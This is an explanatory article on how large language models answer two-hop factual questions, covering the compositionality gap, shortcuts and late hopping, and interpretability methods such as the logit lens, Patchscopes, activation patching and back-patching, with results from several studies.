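# Multi-hop shortcuts and late hopping in large language models

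## What a two-hop question requires of a language model

Answering a two-hop question requires joining two facts through an intermediate entity that the question does not name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as its running example. A person completes it by recalling that John Lennon performed the song, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, often gives the right name immediately, without mentioning Lennon. It may have joined the two facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning, or it may have reached "Yoko Ono" in some way that did not involve Lennon.

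In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) explain why the difference matters for correcting a model's factual errors. A correction to one fact carries over to every answer the model derives from it, but not to an answer the model has stored as a separate fact, such as "spouse of the performer of Imagine".

Work on these questions uses a common notation:

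| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity | Imagine |
| r1 | first relation | performer |
| e2 | bridge entity | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | spouse |
| e3 | answer entity | Yoko Ono |

The two facts are the triplets (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)). This works only if each relation has a single value or one that is clearly the best known. The restriction matters even in this example, because Lennon had an earlier wife. The one-hop questions for the two facts are "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". The two-hop question in English reverses the order of the hops, putting "spouse" first, then "performer", then "Imagine".

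### Inside one forward pass

Most current language models are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the standard design as a stack of layers with an input stage below and an output stage above. The input stage splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors, and the updated vector at a token position is called its hidden state. LLaMA 3 8B, one of the models that Biran and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and the larger LLaMA 3 70B has 80. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state for "Imagine" represents little more than the word and its place in the sentence. Some layers higher, it may also carry the information that the word is the title of a song, and whose song it is.

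Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer adds information from the hidden states at earlier positions to the hidden state at a later one, never the reverse. The position of "Imagine" can therefore receive information from "performer", which makes it the first place where both halves of the first hop can come together. The prediction comes from the final word, "is", so whatever the model works out at "Imagine" has to be moved there.

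The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward sublayer, processes each position separately. Much factual recall appears to happen here. Biran and colleagues looked for the sublayers that moved the model's eventual answer to the top of its ranking of possible next tokens. When the answer was correct, these were more often MLP sublayers than attention sublayers in all six models. The figures were 68.5% of cases against 28.8% in LLaMA 2 13B, and 33.2% against 25.5% in LLaMA 2 7B. Attention evidently does more than move information between positions. The measurement shows where the answer reaches the top of the ranking, which is not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

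All layers share this design, but each has its own weights, the numbers set during training, so one layer may be able to look up something that another cannot. After the last layer has run, the output stage turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one token. That completes one forward pass, and generating the next token takes another.

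### Why the order of the layers matters

In a single forward pass, computation moves up through the layers once. A hidden state at one layer can therefore influence only higher layers, at its own position and at later ones (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*). A longer prompt does not help by itself, because more input makes the computation wider but not deeper (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*).

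Suppose a model has 32 layers and only layer 10 can supply the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. When the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", the hidden state at the last position represents both Lennon and the request for a spouse by layer 10, so the lookup succeeds. When the prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model must first work out the bridge entity, John Lennon. The lookup still succeeds if the lower layers do this by layer 6 and attention carries the result to the last position by layer 9. But if the bridge entity emerges only at layer 20, layer 10 has already run on a hidden state that did not yet represent Lennon, and none of the remaining layers can supply the fact. The model then fails, although it would answer both one-hop questions correctly.

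This is late hopping, in which the model resolves the bridge entity only after the layers that can supply the knowledge for the second hop. Unlike the invented model, real models must be able to supply some facts from their upper layers, since otherwise the second hop could never succeed after the first. A two-hop question always has two steps, and a stack of 32 layers has room for two lookups, so the number of layers alone is not the obstacle. He and colleagues prove that a fixed number of passes cannot solve certain tasks, but in those tasks the number of sequential steps grows with the input. The second hop depends on whether the right fact is available above the layer where the model resolves the bridge entity.

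Writing the intermediate step removes the difficulty. Suppose the model first produces "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon." Those tokens join the input, and on the next pass Lennon's name enters at the first layer, with layer 10 still ahead. Tirosh and colleagues note that in an ordinary transformer, information can return from the last layer to the first only through a written token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, but a name may need only two or three tokens. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought, and each token in them gives the model another pass through all the layers. Biran and colleagues imitated this restart without any writing by copying a late hidden state into an earlier layer, an intervention they call back-patching.

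### The compositionality gap

Researchers had measured the failure before anyone traced it to particular layers. Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, named it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both one-hop questions correctly.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 two-hop questions and answers both one-hop questions correctly for 600 of them. It gets 390 of those 600 right in their two-hop form and 210 wrong, so the gap is 210/600, or 35%. If it also gets 20 two-hop questions right among the other 400, where it missed at least one of the single facts, its overall accuracy is 410/1,000, or 41%. Those 20 answers do not affect the gap, but they are suspicious because the model seems to have lacked a fact it needed.

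Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's models of the early 2020s, on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), later work took the result to mean that a larger model alone does not solve the problem, but that written steps can narrow the gap. Those models are now several generations old, and newer measurements modify the finding. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). In the OLMo 2 family it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Size helped, but with diminishing returns, and the Llama 3 gap did not improve between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. These percentages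 are not directly comparable with the GPT-3 results, because they average over four tasks, including arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and the prompts were lists of input-output pairs instead of full questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly. Part of that difference may come from other features of o4-mini, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it built the model.

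*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on answering without written steps. It uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", with templates chosen so that always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The Opus 4 and Gemini scores depend on adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question; without it, they were 17% and 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and allows a small chance that some hidden reasoning still occurred. These accuracies cannot be converted into gaps, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model lacked one of the facts.

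The failure is easy to reproduce in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Together the models missed one of 120 single-hop questions, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right on the first phrasing. Their typical error was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

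The gap is a weak measure of combining facts because it treats one correct answer as knowledge. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a single fact as known only if the model gave it consistently across several paraphrases. On their questions about dates and the order of events, this stricter test excluded between 15% and 44% of the cases that the usual one would have accepted. Some apparent failures to combine facts are therefore due to inconsistent recall of the facts themselves.

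### Four routes through the same question

Four things can happen when a model meets "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

When a model makes the two hops in order, its lower layers first identify "John Lennon" at the position of "Imagine". Attention carries this result to the last position, where higher layers use it to look up Lennon's spouse, and the model answers "Yoko Ono".

In a shortcut, the model goes directly from "Imagine" and "spouse" to "Yoko Ono", an association it can learn because the names appear together in its training text. It does not use the word "performer". Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts by deleting the first relation, which leaves "The spouse of Imagine is". Songs have no spouses, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" does not need the whole question.

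A model can also *guess a common answer* without using the song's title. Biran and colleagues deleted the title too, and a model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" is naming a famous spouse of a famous performer. A guess is strictly an extreme kind of shortcut, since it also uses only part of the question. It should be treated separately because it would produce the same name for any song, whereas the association with "Imagine" would not.

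The model may resolve the bridge too late, identifying "John Lennon" only in layers above those that could supply his spouse. It will then usually answer wrongly, perhaps naming another musician's wife or Lennon himself. The "Denmark" answers fit this pattern, though we can't tell from a wrong answer alone in which layer the failure began.

Two ordered hops, a shortcut and a lucky guess can all produce the same answer, and a test that marks only the answer gives each of them full credit. The compositionality gap has the same problem, because a model may know both facts and still answer by association, and every such success makes the gap smaller. A small gap can mean that the model combines facts well, or that the test includes many famous couples, whose names are strongly associated. In the invented calculation, the 20 correct answers with a missing fact give a rough indication of how often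 the model used something other than two hops. They probably understate it, because the entities whose facts a model knows tend to be famous, and famous entities also tend to have strong associations that the model can exploit.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of this mixture in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite could nearly always be decoded from its hidden states on the way to the answer, but the director's name could almost never be decoded when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. This does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the name may have been present in a form the decoding method could not recover. But across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate entity could be decoded (r² = 0.22).

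Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several routes at once, from matching words that often occur together to actual multi-hop reasoning. For example, a model may rank "Yoko Ono" highest because both Lennon and the song title are associated with her.

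## How researchers read and alter a model's hidden states

Researchers examine a model's hidden states to find out which route it took to its answer. They can read a hidden state by translating its numbers into words and checking whether "John Lennon" appears. An entity is decodable if a reading method can recover it this way. But a model may represent Lennon without using that representation to find his spouse, so to show that it uses the bridge entity, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see how the answer changes.

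### The logit lens

The simplest reading method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. At the end of a normal pass, the output stage multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state x from any layer:

softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, the multiplication gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, and the hidden state at "Imagine" in layer 15 gave "John" a score of 3, "song" a score of 1 and "Paul" a score of 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 23.8. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so layer 15 seems to represent John Lennon, or at least someone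 named John.

Yang and colleagues measure a model's recall of the bridge entity as the logarithm of the probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the entity's name. This score is ambiguous because different names can share a first token, as John Coltrane and John Denver share "John". The researchers rely on comparisons between prompts instead of single readings. For example, they check whether the score for "Stevie" rises when "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is" becomes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", since Stevie Wonder sang the second song. If the lens assigns a high probability to "Stevie" in every prompt, the comparison largely cancels out that bias.

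The lens also assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the final layer, which is roughly true of later layers but much less so of early ones. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the lens systematically favored some tokens over others until the end of the network in one GPT-Neo model, and that it worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This predicts the output better but is poor at finding a bridge. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. For example, it might show "Yoko" in a layer where the model is still working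 with Lennon.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. For example, they could run a model on thousands of song titles, save the layer 10 hidden state at the end of each title, and train the probe to pick the song's performer from that state. They would then test it on new titles. If the probe picks Lennon for "Imagine", the hidden state contains information that distinguishes Lennon from the other candidates.

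A probe may pick Lennon from a list of performers even if the hidden state does not represent his full identity. If he is the only British performer on the list, a hidden state that represents only "British" is enough. The researchers also have to fix the list in advance, and *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this becomes hard with many classes, such as thousands of bridge entities. Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation, because it may pick up information that the model encodes but does not use.

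### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses a language model to put a hidden state into words. For the running example, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at "Imagine" in one layer, the source layer.
2. If a different model is to do the reading, convert the hidden state to that model's format. Otherwise leave it as it is.
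3. Start a new run on a target prompt: "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: ..., Samsung: ..., x". The omitted parts describe DiCaprio and Samsung in the same style.
4. At a chosen target layer, replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

The examples encourage the model to name and describe whatever "x" now represents. If that is Lennon, it might write "John Lennon was an English musician", which avoids the first-token problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to trace how a model interpreted the name "Alexander the Great". At the last word, the descriptions were of Great Britain in the lower layers, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

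Patchscopes can also read layers where the logit lens fails. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover the bridge entity from early hidden states where the logit lens did not yet rank it among the top tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with trained probes on twelve factual and commonsense tasks. Patchscopes needed no training data, and did clearly better on six tasks and about equally well on five.

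However, the target run may infer the bridge by itself. If the hidden state at "Imagine" represents only the song, the model could still continue with "Imagine is a song by John Lennon", because the layers above the target layer can retrieve the performer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. Their method does separate the hidden state from the rest of the original question, so "spouse" and "performer" can affect the result only through what the saved state already contains. A successful reading therefore shows that a model can get from this hidden state to Lennon, not that the state already represents him.

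The lowest layers cause a different problem because their hidden states give the target run little usable information. The model may then write almost anything, and it often writes about countries, cities and other common subjects. If the bridge entity happens to be France, a random text about France looks like a success. Such accidents are more likely because Biran and colleagues insert each hidden state into every target layer and generate three texts each time. In a model with 32 layers, this makes 96 texts per source layer, only one of which has to match.

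Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tried to remove the accidental matches by discarding the texts least similar to the original question. Mild filtering changed little. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, discarding 90% of the texts across the whole dataset raised the average layer at which the bridge first appeared at the question's named entity from 4.6 to 6.3. A claim that a model resolves the bridge "by layer 5" can therefore depend on how strictly the texts were filtered.

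Patchscopes also misses some entities. On questions that the six models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found the answer entity at the last position in only 71% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, although the answer must come from that position. They attribute the shortfall to approximations in decoding and regard their results in general as lower bounds. This is reasonable for missed entities, but accidental matches raise the count.

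### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks the flow of information from one position to another. In each attention sublayer, the position of "is" gives a score to every position it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Researchers set the score for "Imagine" to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If the answer changes, it depended on information that moved along this path. Biran and colleagues block the path in seven consecutive layers at a time, because the transfer is spread over several layers and blocking only one might have no effect.

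The result does not show what information the knockout blocked. A model that makes two ordered hops has to move Lennon from "Imagine" to "is", but a model that associates the song directly with Yoko Ono has to move that association along the same path, and the knockout stops both. The knockout also increases the weight on the remaining words. Suppose "is" takes 50% of its information from "Imagine", 30% from "performer" and 20% from itself. The weights must add up to 100%, so after the knockout they become 0%, 60% and 40%. The change in the answer may partly come from this extra weight.

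If blocking changes nothing, the information may have moved in layers outside the blocked window. If the question has more words after the title, the information could also have passed through one of those words.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or the output of one sublayer, with its counterpart from another run. (Back-patching is one variant.) Liu and colleagues use three runs. The clean run processes the original question. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for the named entity, "Imagine" in our example, so that the model can no longer tell which song it is. The patched run is the clean run again, except that one hidden state comes from the corrupted run. The effect of that hidden state is

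effect = P_clean − P_patched

where P is the probability of the correct answer. With invented numbers:

| Run | Probability of "Yoko Ono" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | |
| Patched at "Imagine", layer 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Patched at "Imagine", layer 25 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Patched at "is", layer 25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In this model, the answer depends heavily on the hidden state at "Imagine" in layer 6. By layer 25, damaging the hidden state at that word hardly affects the answer, because the information has already moved to "is".

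Causal tracing usually works in the opposite direction. It starts from the corrupted run and restores one clean hidden state. If restoring the hidden state for "Imagine" in layer 6 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45, it recovers 0.40 of the lost 0.55. Liu and colleagues prefer to damage a clean run, because noise in the song's name disrupts the whole computation and makes it hard to isolate what a later hidden state contributes.

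The two versions can give different results when a model has more than one route to an answer. Suppose it can reach "Yoko Ono" either through Lennon or through a direct association, it uses both, and either would be enough. Damaging one route leaves the answer intact, so the effect is close to zero even though the model was using that route. Restoring either one brings the answer back. A small effect in the damaging version is therefore weak evidence that a hidden state played no part.

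Patching a whole hidden state also transfers everything in it. The state at "Imagine" may represent the title, the fact that it is a song, Lennon, and perhaps already Yoko Ono. An effect of 0.40 shows that something in the state influences the output, but not that it is the representation of Lennon.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers build attribution graphs to try to separate the information mixed together in a hidden state. They first train a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions called features, so that they can describe any hidden state by the few features active in it. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For a single prompt, they then estimate how much each feature contributed to features in later layers and to the answer. The estimate uses a linear approximation, which treats contributions as if they added up. They draw the strongest contributions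 as arrows in the graph.

In the running example, arrows from "Imagine" and "performer" to a Lennon feature, and from there to "Yoko Ono", would suggest two hops. An arrow that bypasses the Lennon feature would suggest a shortcut, and one graph can contain both. But the dictionary may have no feature for Lennon, so his role could be invisible or hidden under a broader label such as "British musicians". The approximation may also leave out part of what the model does. Researchers therefore need to test an important arrow by altering the feature it starts from.

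### Altering only the bridge

Yang and colleagues found a way to alter the bridge without a dictionary. They calculate which small change to a hidden state would most increase the logit-lens score for "Stevie". They then check whether moving the state in that direction makes the model's output for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The test works even if the model is wrong about his mother, because it compares two outputs instead of checking the answer.

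The results gave stronger evidence that the model recalled the bridge than that it used it. In LLaMA 2 70B, the right song title raised recall of the bridge in up to 78% of prompts, but strengthening that recall made the outputs more similar in at most 61%. Each figure comes from the layer with the strongest result, and chance would give 50% in both tests.

Gurnee and colleagues made a much larger change, in Anthropic's Claude models. Their reading tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a matrix for each layer that describes how small changes to the layer's hidden states affect the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix corrects for the layer's different encoding. The logit lens then ranks the words that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The ranking is mostly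 noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

The lens also assigns each single-token word a direction in the space of hidden states, so researchers can swap one concept for another. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the hidden states pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts at every position, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

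They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the unspoken intermediate with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the "spider" direction might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, they also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the stack, which suggests that the model was using the intermediate before it had worked out the answer.

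This is stronger evidence of two hops than any reading of hidden states, because a direct association between webs and the number 8 could not produce a 6. It does not show that the unaltered model relied only on the spider, since a strong inserted "ant" might override a shortcut running alongside. In a related test with 192 exchanges, the failed exchanges were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly readable. The model may have bypassed the concept in those cases, or it may have represented it in a way that a single-token direction does not capture. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 questions correctly before any alteration, so the experiment does not explain why models fail when they know both facts.

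### Decodable but unused, used but undetected

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a readable concept can matter for some tasks and not for others. They gave the model short Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it did not need the concept for that task. Similarly, a model could answer "Yoko Ono" without using a readable "John Lennon".

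Even when a model uses a bridge, a probe may be reading mostly a part of the hidden state that has little direct effect on the answer. For 90 two-hop prompts, the same researchers built a probe direction for each bridge by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each direction into a part that the Jacobian lens could express in words, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the small part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

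The opposite error is to conclude that a bridge is absent because no method finds it. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue texts with fixed-width lines, which requires tracking the number of characters. The model broke lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers became readable, and exchanging them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but in the first it was in a form that the lens could not read.

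The table compares the methods on the four questions that matter for a two-hop answer. "Where" means the token position and "when" means the layer.

| Method | Is the bridge present? | Is it used? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Yes, if its first token is distinctive | No | Yes | Upper layers only; may detect it late |
| Linear probe | Yes, for entities in its training list | No | Yes | First layer where the probe succeeds |
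| Patchscopes | Yes, unless the target run inferred it | No | Yes | Roughly; unreliable in the lowest layers |
| Attention knockout | No | Only whether something from a position is needed | The path between two positions | The blocked layers |
| Activation patching, causal tracing | No, if the whole state is exchanged | Only whether the state matters | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution graph | Yes, if the dictionary has a feature for it | Suggests it; needs an alteration to confirm | Yes | Yes |
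| Nudging or exchanging the bridge | Needs a reading method first | Yes, if the answer follows the change | Only if limited to one position | Only if limited to some layers |

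## When the second hop comes too late

The claim that models resolve the bridge entity too late comes mainly from two 2024 studies. Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second, and Biran and colleagues proposed late hopping to explain why models fail even when they know both facts. Both groups tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters, which developers have since replaced. Later experiments support parts of the explanation and cast doubt on others.

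### TwoHopFact and its two scores

Yang and colleagues built the TwoHopFact dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with the one-hop prompt for its second fact. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "founder of person's undergraduate university". They ran the prompts on three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

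The entity recall score measures the first hop using the logit-lens score for the first token of the bridge entity's name. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", this is the score for "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The model succeeded at the first hop if this score was higher than in an altered prompt that no longer described Stevie Wonder.

The researchers replaced "the singer of 'Superstition'" with either "the singer of 'Thriller'", which changes the song, or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", which changes the relation. Changing the relation is the harder test because the song title stays in both prompts. A model that only associates "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would recall him equally well in both. At its best layer, the 7B model succeeded in 71% of prompts when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed. The 70B model reached 78% and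 76%, so it depended much less on the title alone.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output for the two-hop prompt with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If P₂ and P₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, the consistency score is

−½ H(P₂, P₁) − ½ H(P₁, P₂), where H(Q, P) = −Σ P log Q

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when Q gives a low probability to tokens that P favors. The score is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is supposed to mean that the outputs are more similar. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the model, given the one-hop prompt, assigns 80% probability to "Lula", the name of Wonder's mother.

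| Probability of "Lula" on the two-hop prompt | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.80 |
| 70% | −0.58 |
| 80% | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.45 |

The score is higher at 90% than at 80%, even though the two outputs are identical at 80%. It rises with confidence as well as similarity, so a change that only increases the model's confidence in its top answer can look like a successful second hop. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the researchers considered and rejected, does not have this problem.

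When the researchers nudged the hidden state toward "Stevie", consistency rose in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three trained models, from smallest to largest, again at the best layer. In a model with random weights, it rose in half of prompts.

Evidence for the first hop appeared in about 70% of cases and for the second in about 60%. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This is about as often as they would succeed together if they were independent, so the joint figure adds little to the other two as evidence that the model joins the hops. In the 7B model, with the song changed, the expected rate under independence is 45% (71% × 64%), and the observed peak was 46%. With the relation changed, the expected rate is 40%, and the observed peak was 38%.

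The averages also hide large differences between question types. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts when the song or other named entity changed. One type, which asked for a country's national anthem, did so in all three models and with both kinds of change. Other types showed almost no sign of a second hop.

Size improved only the first hop. When the entity changed, the number of types with strong first-hop evidence (a success rate above 80%) rose from 18 in the 7B model to 34 in the 70B model. The number with strong second-hop evidence fell from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might explain why Press and colleagues had not seen the compositionality gap shrink in larger models. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap did shrink with size in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, which makes the explanation less convincing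 as a general rule. Results from three models in one family cannot show whether the second hop failed to improve because of the transformer design or because of how Meta trained LLaMA 2.

The TwoHopFact results don't show why models answer wrongly, because neither score depends on whether the answer is correct. The study also measured both hops through one layer at a time, so it would miss a first hop that happened in one layer but took effect through another.

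### Following the two entities through the layers

Biran and colleagues compared two-hop questions that models answered correctly with ones they answered incorrectly. They drew 82,020 questions from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could answer from only part of the question. This left 70,000 to 75,000 questions per model. They tested LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

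For each model, the researchers assembled a set of correct answers and a set of failures, which were questions the model got wrong although it answered both one-hop questions correctly. After they balanced the types of bridge entity, the sets were much smaller than the original pool, with 172 to 656 correct answers and 202 to 595 failures per model. For the correct answers, they confirmed that the model knew the first fact but did not separately check that it knew the second. The model may therefore have reached some of these answers without using the second fact, despite the filtering.

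"Hopping Too Late" used Patchscopes to look for entities at two positions, the end of the description ("Imagine") and the last token ("is"). When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first became decodable at "Imagine" at layer 7.7 on average. Attention knockout and two reading methods first detected relevant information passing to "is" at about layer 15.5, and the answer became decodable there at layer 16.9. The averages followed the same order in all six models, which is the order that two hops would require.

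Averages over hundreds of questions do not establish the order within each question, and Liu and colleagues later disputed that order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers newer support for it. In the model it examined, the bridge was highly probable at the first relation's position by layer 5, and the answer's probability began to rise at the second relation's position only after that. This result also comes from reading hidden states, so it shows a sequence but does not prove that the later step depends on the earlier one.

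Late hopping makes a more specific prediction, which is that the bridge should appear later in the failures than in the correct answers.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge first decodable, correct answers | Bridge first decodable, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
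| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The bridge appeared later in four models and earlier in two. The difference was three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B, and Biran and colleagues give no margins of error. The averages also exclude the 22% to 59% of questions for which Patchscopes never found the bridge at this position. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference of a layer or two might reflect how well known the entities are. I would call this weak support for late hopping on its own, but the intervention that follows strengthens the case.

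The transfer of information seems to show a clearer pattern, but the comparison is unfair. In five of the six models, information left "Imagine" earlier in the failures than in the correct answers. In LLaMA 3 8B it left at layer 7.5 on average when the model failed, well before the bridge became decodable at layer 11.9. Perhaps attention reads the position too soon, before it represents Lennon. However, a knockout counted for a correct answer only if it made the answer wrong, while any change in the text was enough for a failure. The looser test for failures will tend to find an effect in more layers, including earlier ones.

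Patchscopes could decode the right answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failed cases, depending on the model. This would be unexpected if the upper layers simply lacked the second fact. The second hop may have partly worked, but a competing answer then ranked higher. Alternatively, the saved state may have represented only Lennon and the request for a spouse, and the Patchscopes run itself may have looked up "Yoko Ono".

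### Back-patching

To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues gave the model a second chance to use its lower layers. For a question that the model had answered wrongly, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at one position in a later layer, for example at "is" in layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, up to an earlier layer such as layer 5.
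3. Replace the hidden state at "is" in layer 5 with the saved one. Leave the other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run and see what the model answers.

If the state saved from layer 20 represents Lennon, the layers from 6 upward can now use that representation, so a lookup that only layer 10 can perform becomes possible again. This does not require knowing that the bridge is Lennon, retraining the model, or adding anything to the question.

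They tried this with different combinations of source and target layers, once at "Imagine" and once at "is". The number of combinations depends on the number of layers. The table gives the share of failures for which at least one combination produced the right answer.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
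| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These rates of 32% to 66% are the main evidence for late hopping. They show that the model often has the information it needs to answer, and that rerunning part of its computation can produce the answer. But a question counts toward these rates if at least one combination works, which is an important qualification.

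A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the source layer is later than the target layer. Suppose each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶, or about 39%, which is close to several figures in the table. The effective number of attempts is smaller than 496 because real pairs are not independent; copying from layer 20 to layer 5 has much the same effect as copying from layer 21 to layer 5. The success rate also does not simply rise with the number of pairs, since LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than LLaMA 2 7B but a lower success rate. Accident is unlikely to explain every success, but it could explain a substantial share, especially where the right answer was already near the top of the model's ranking.

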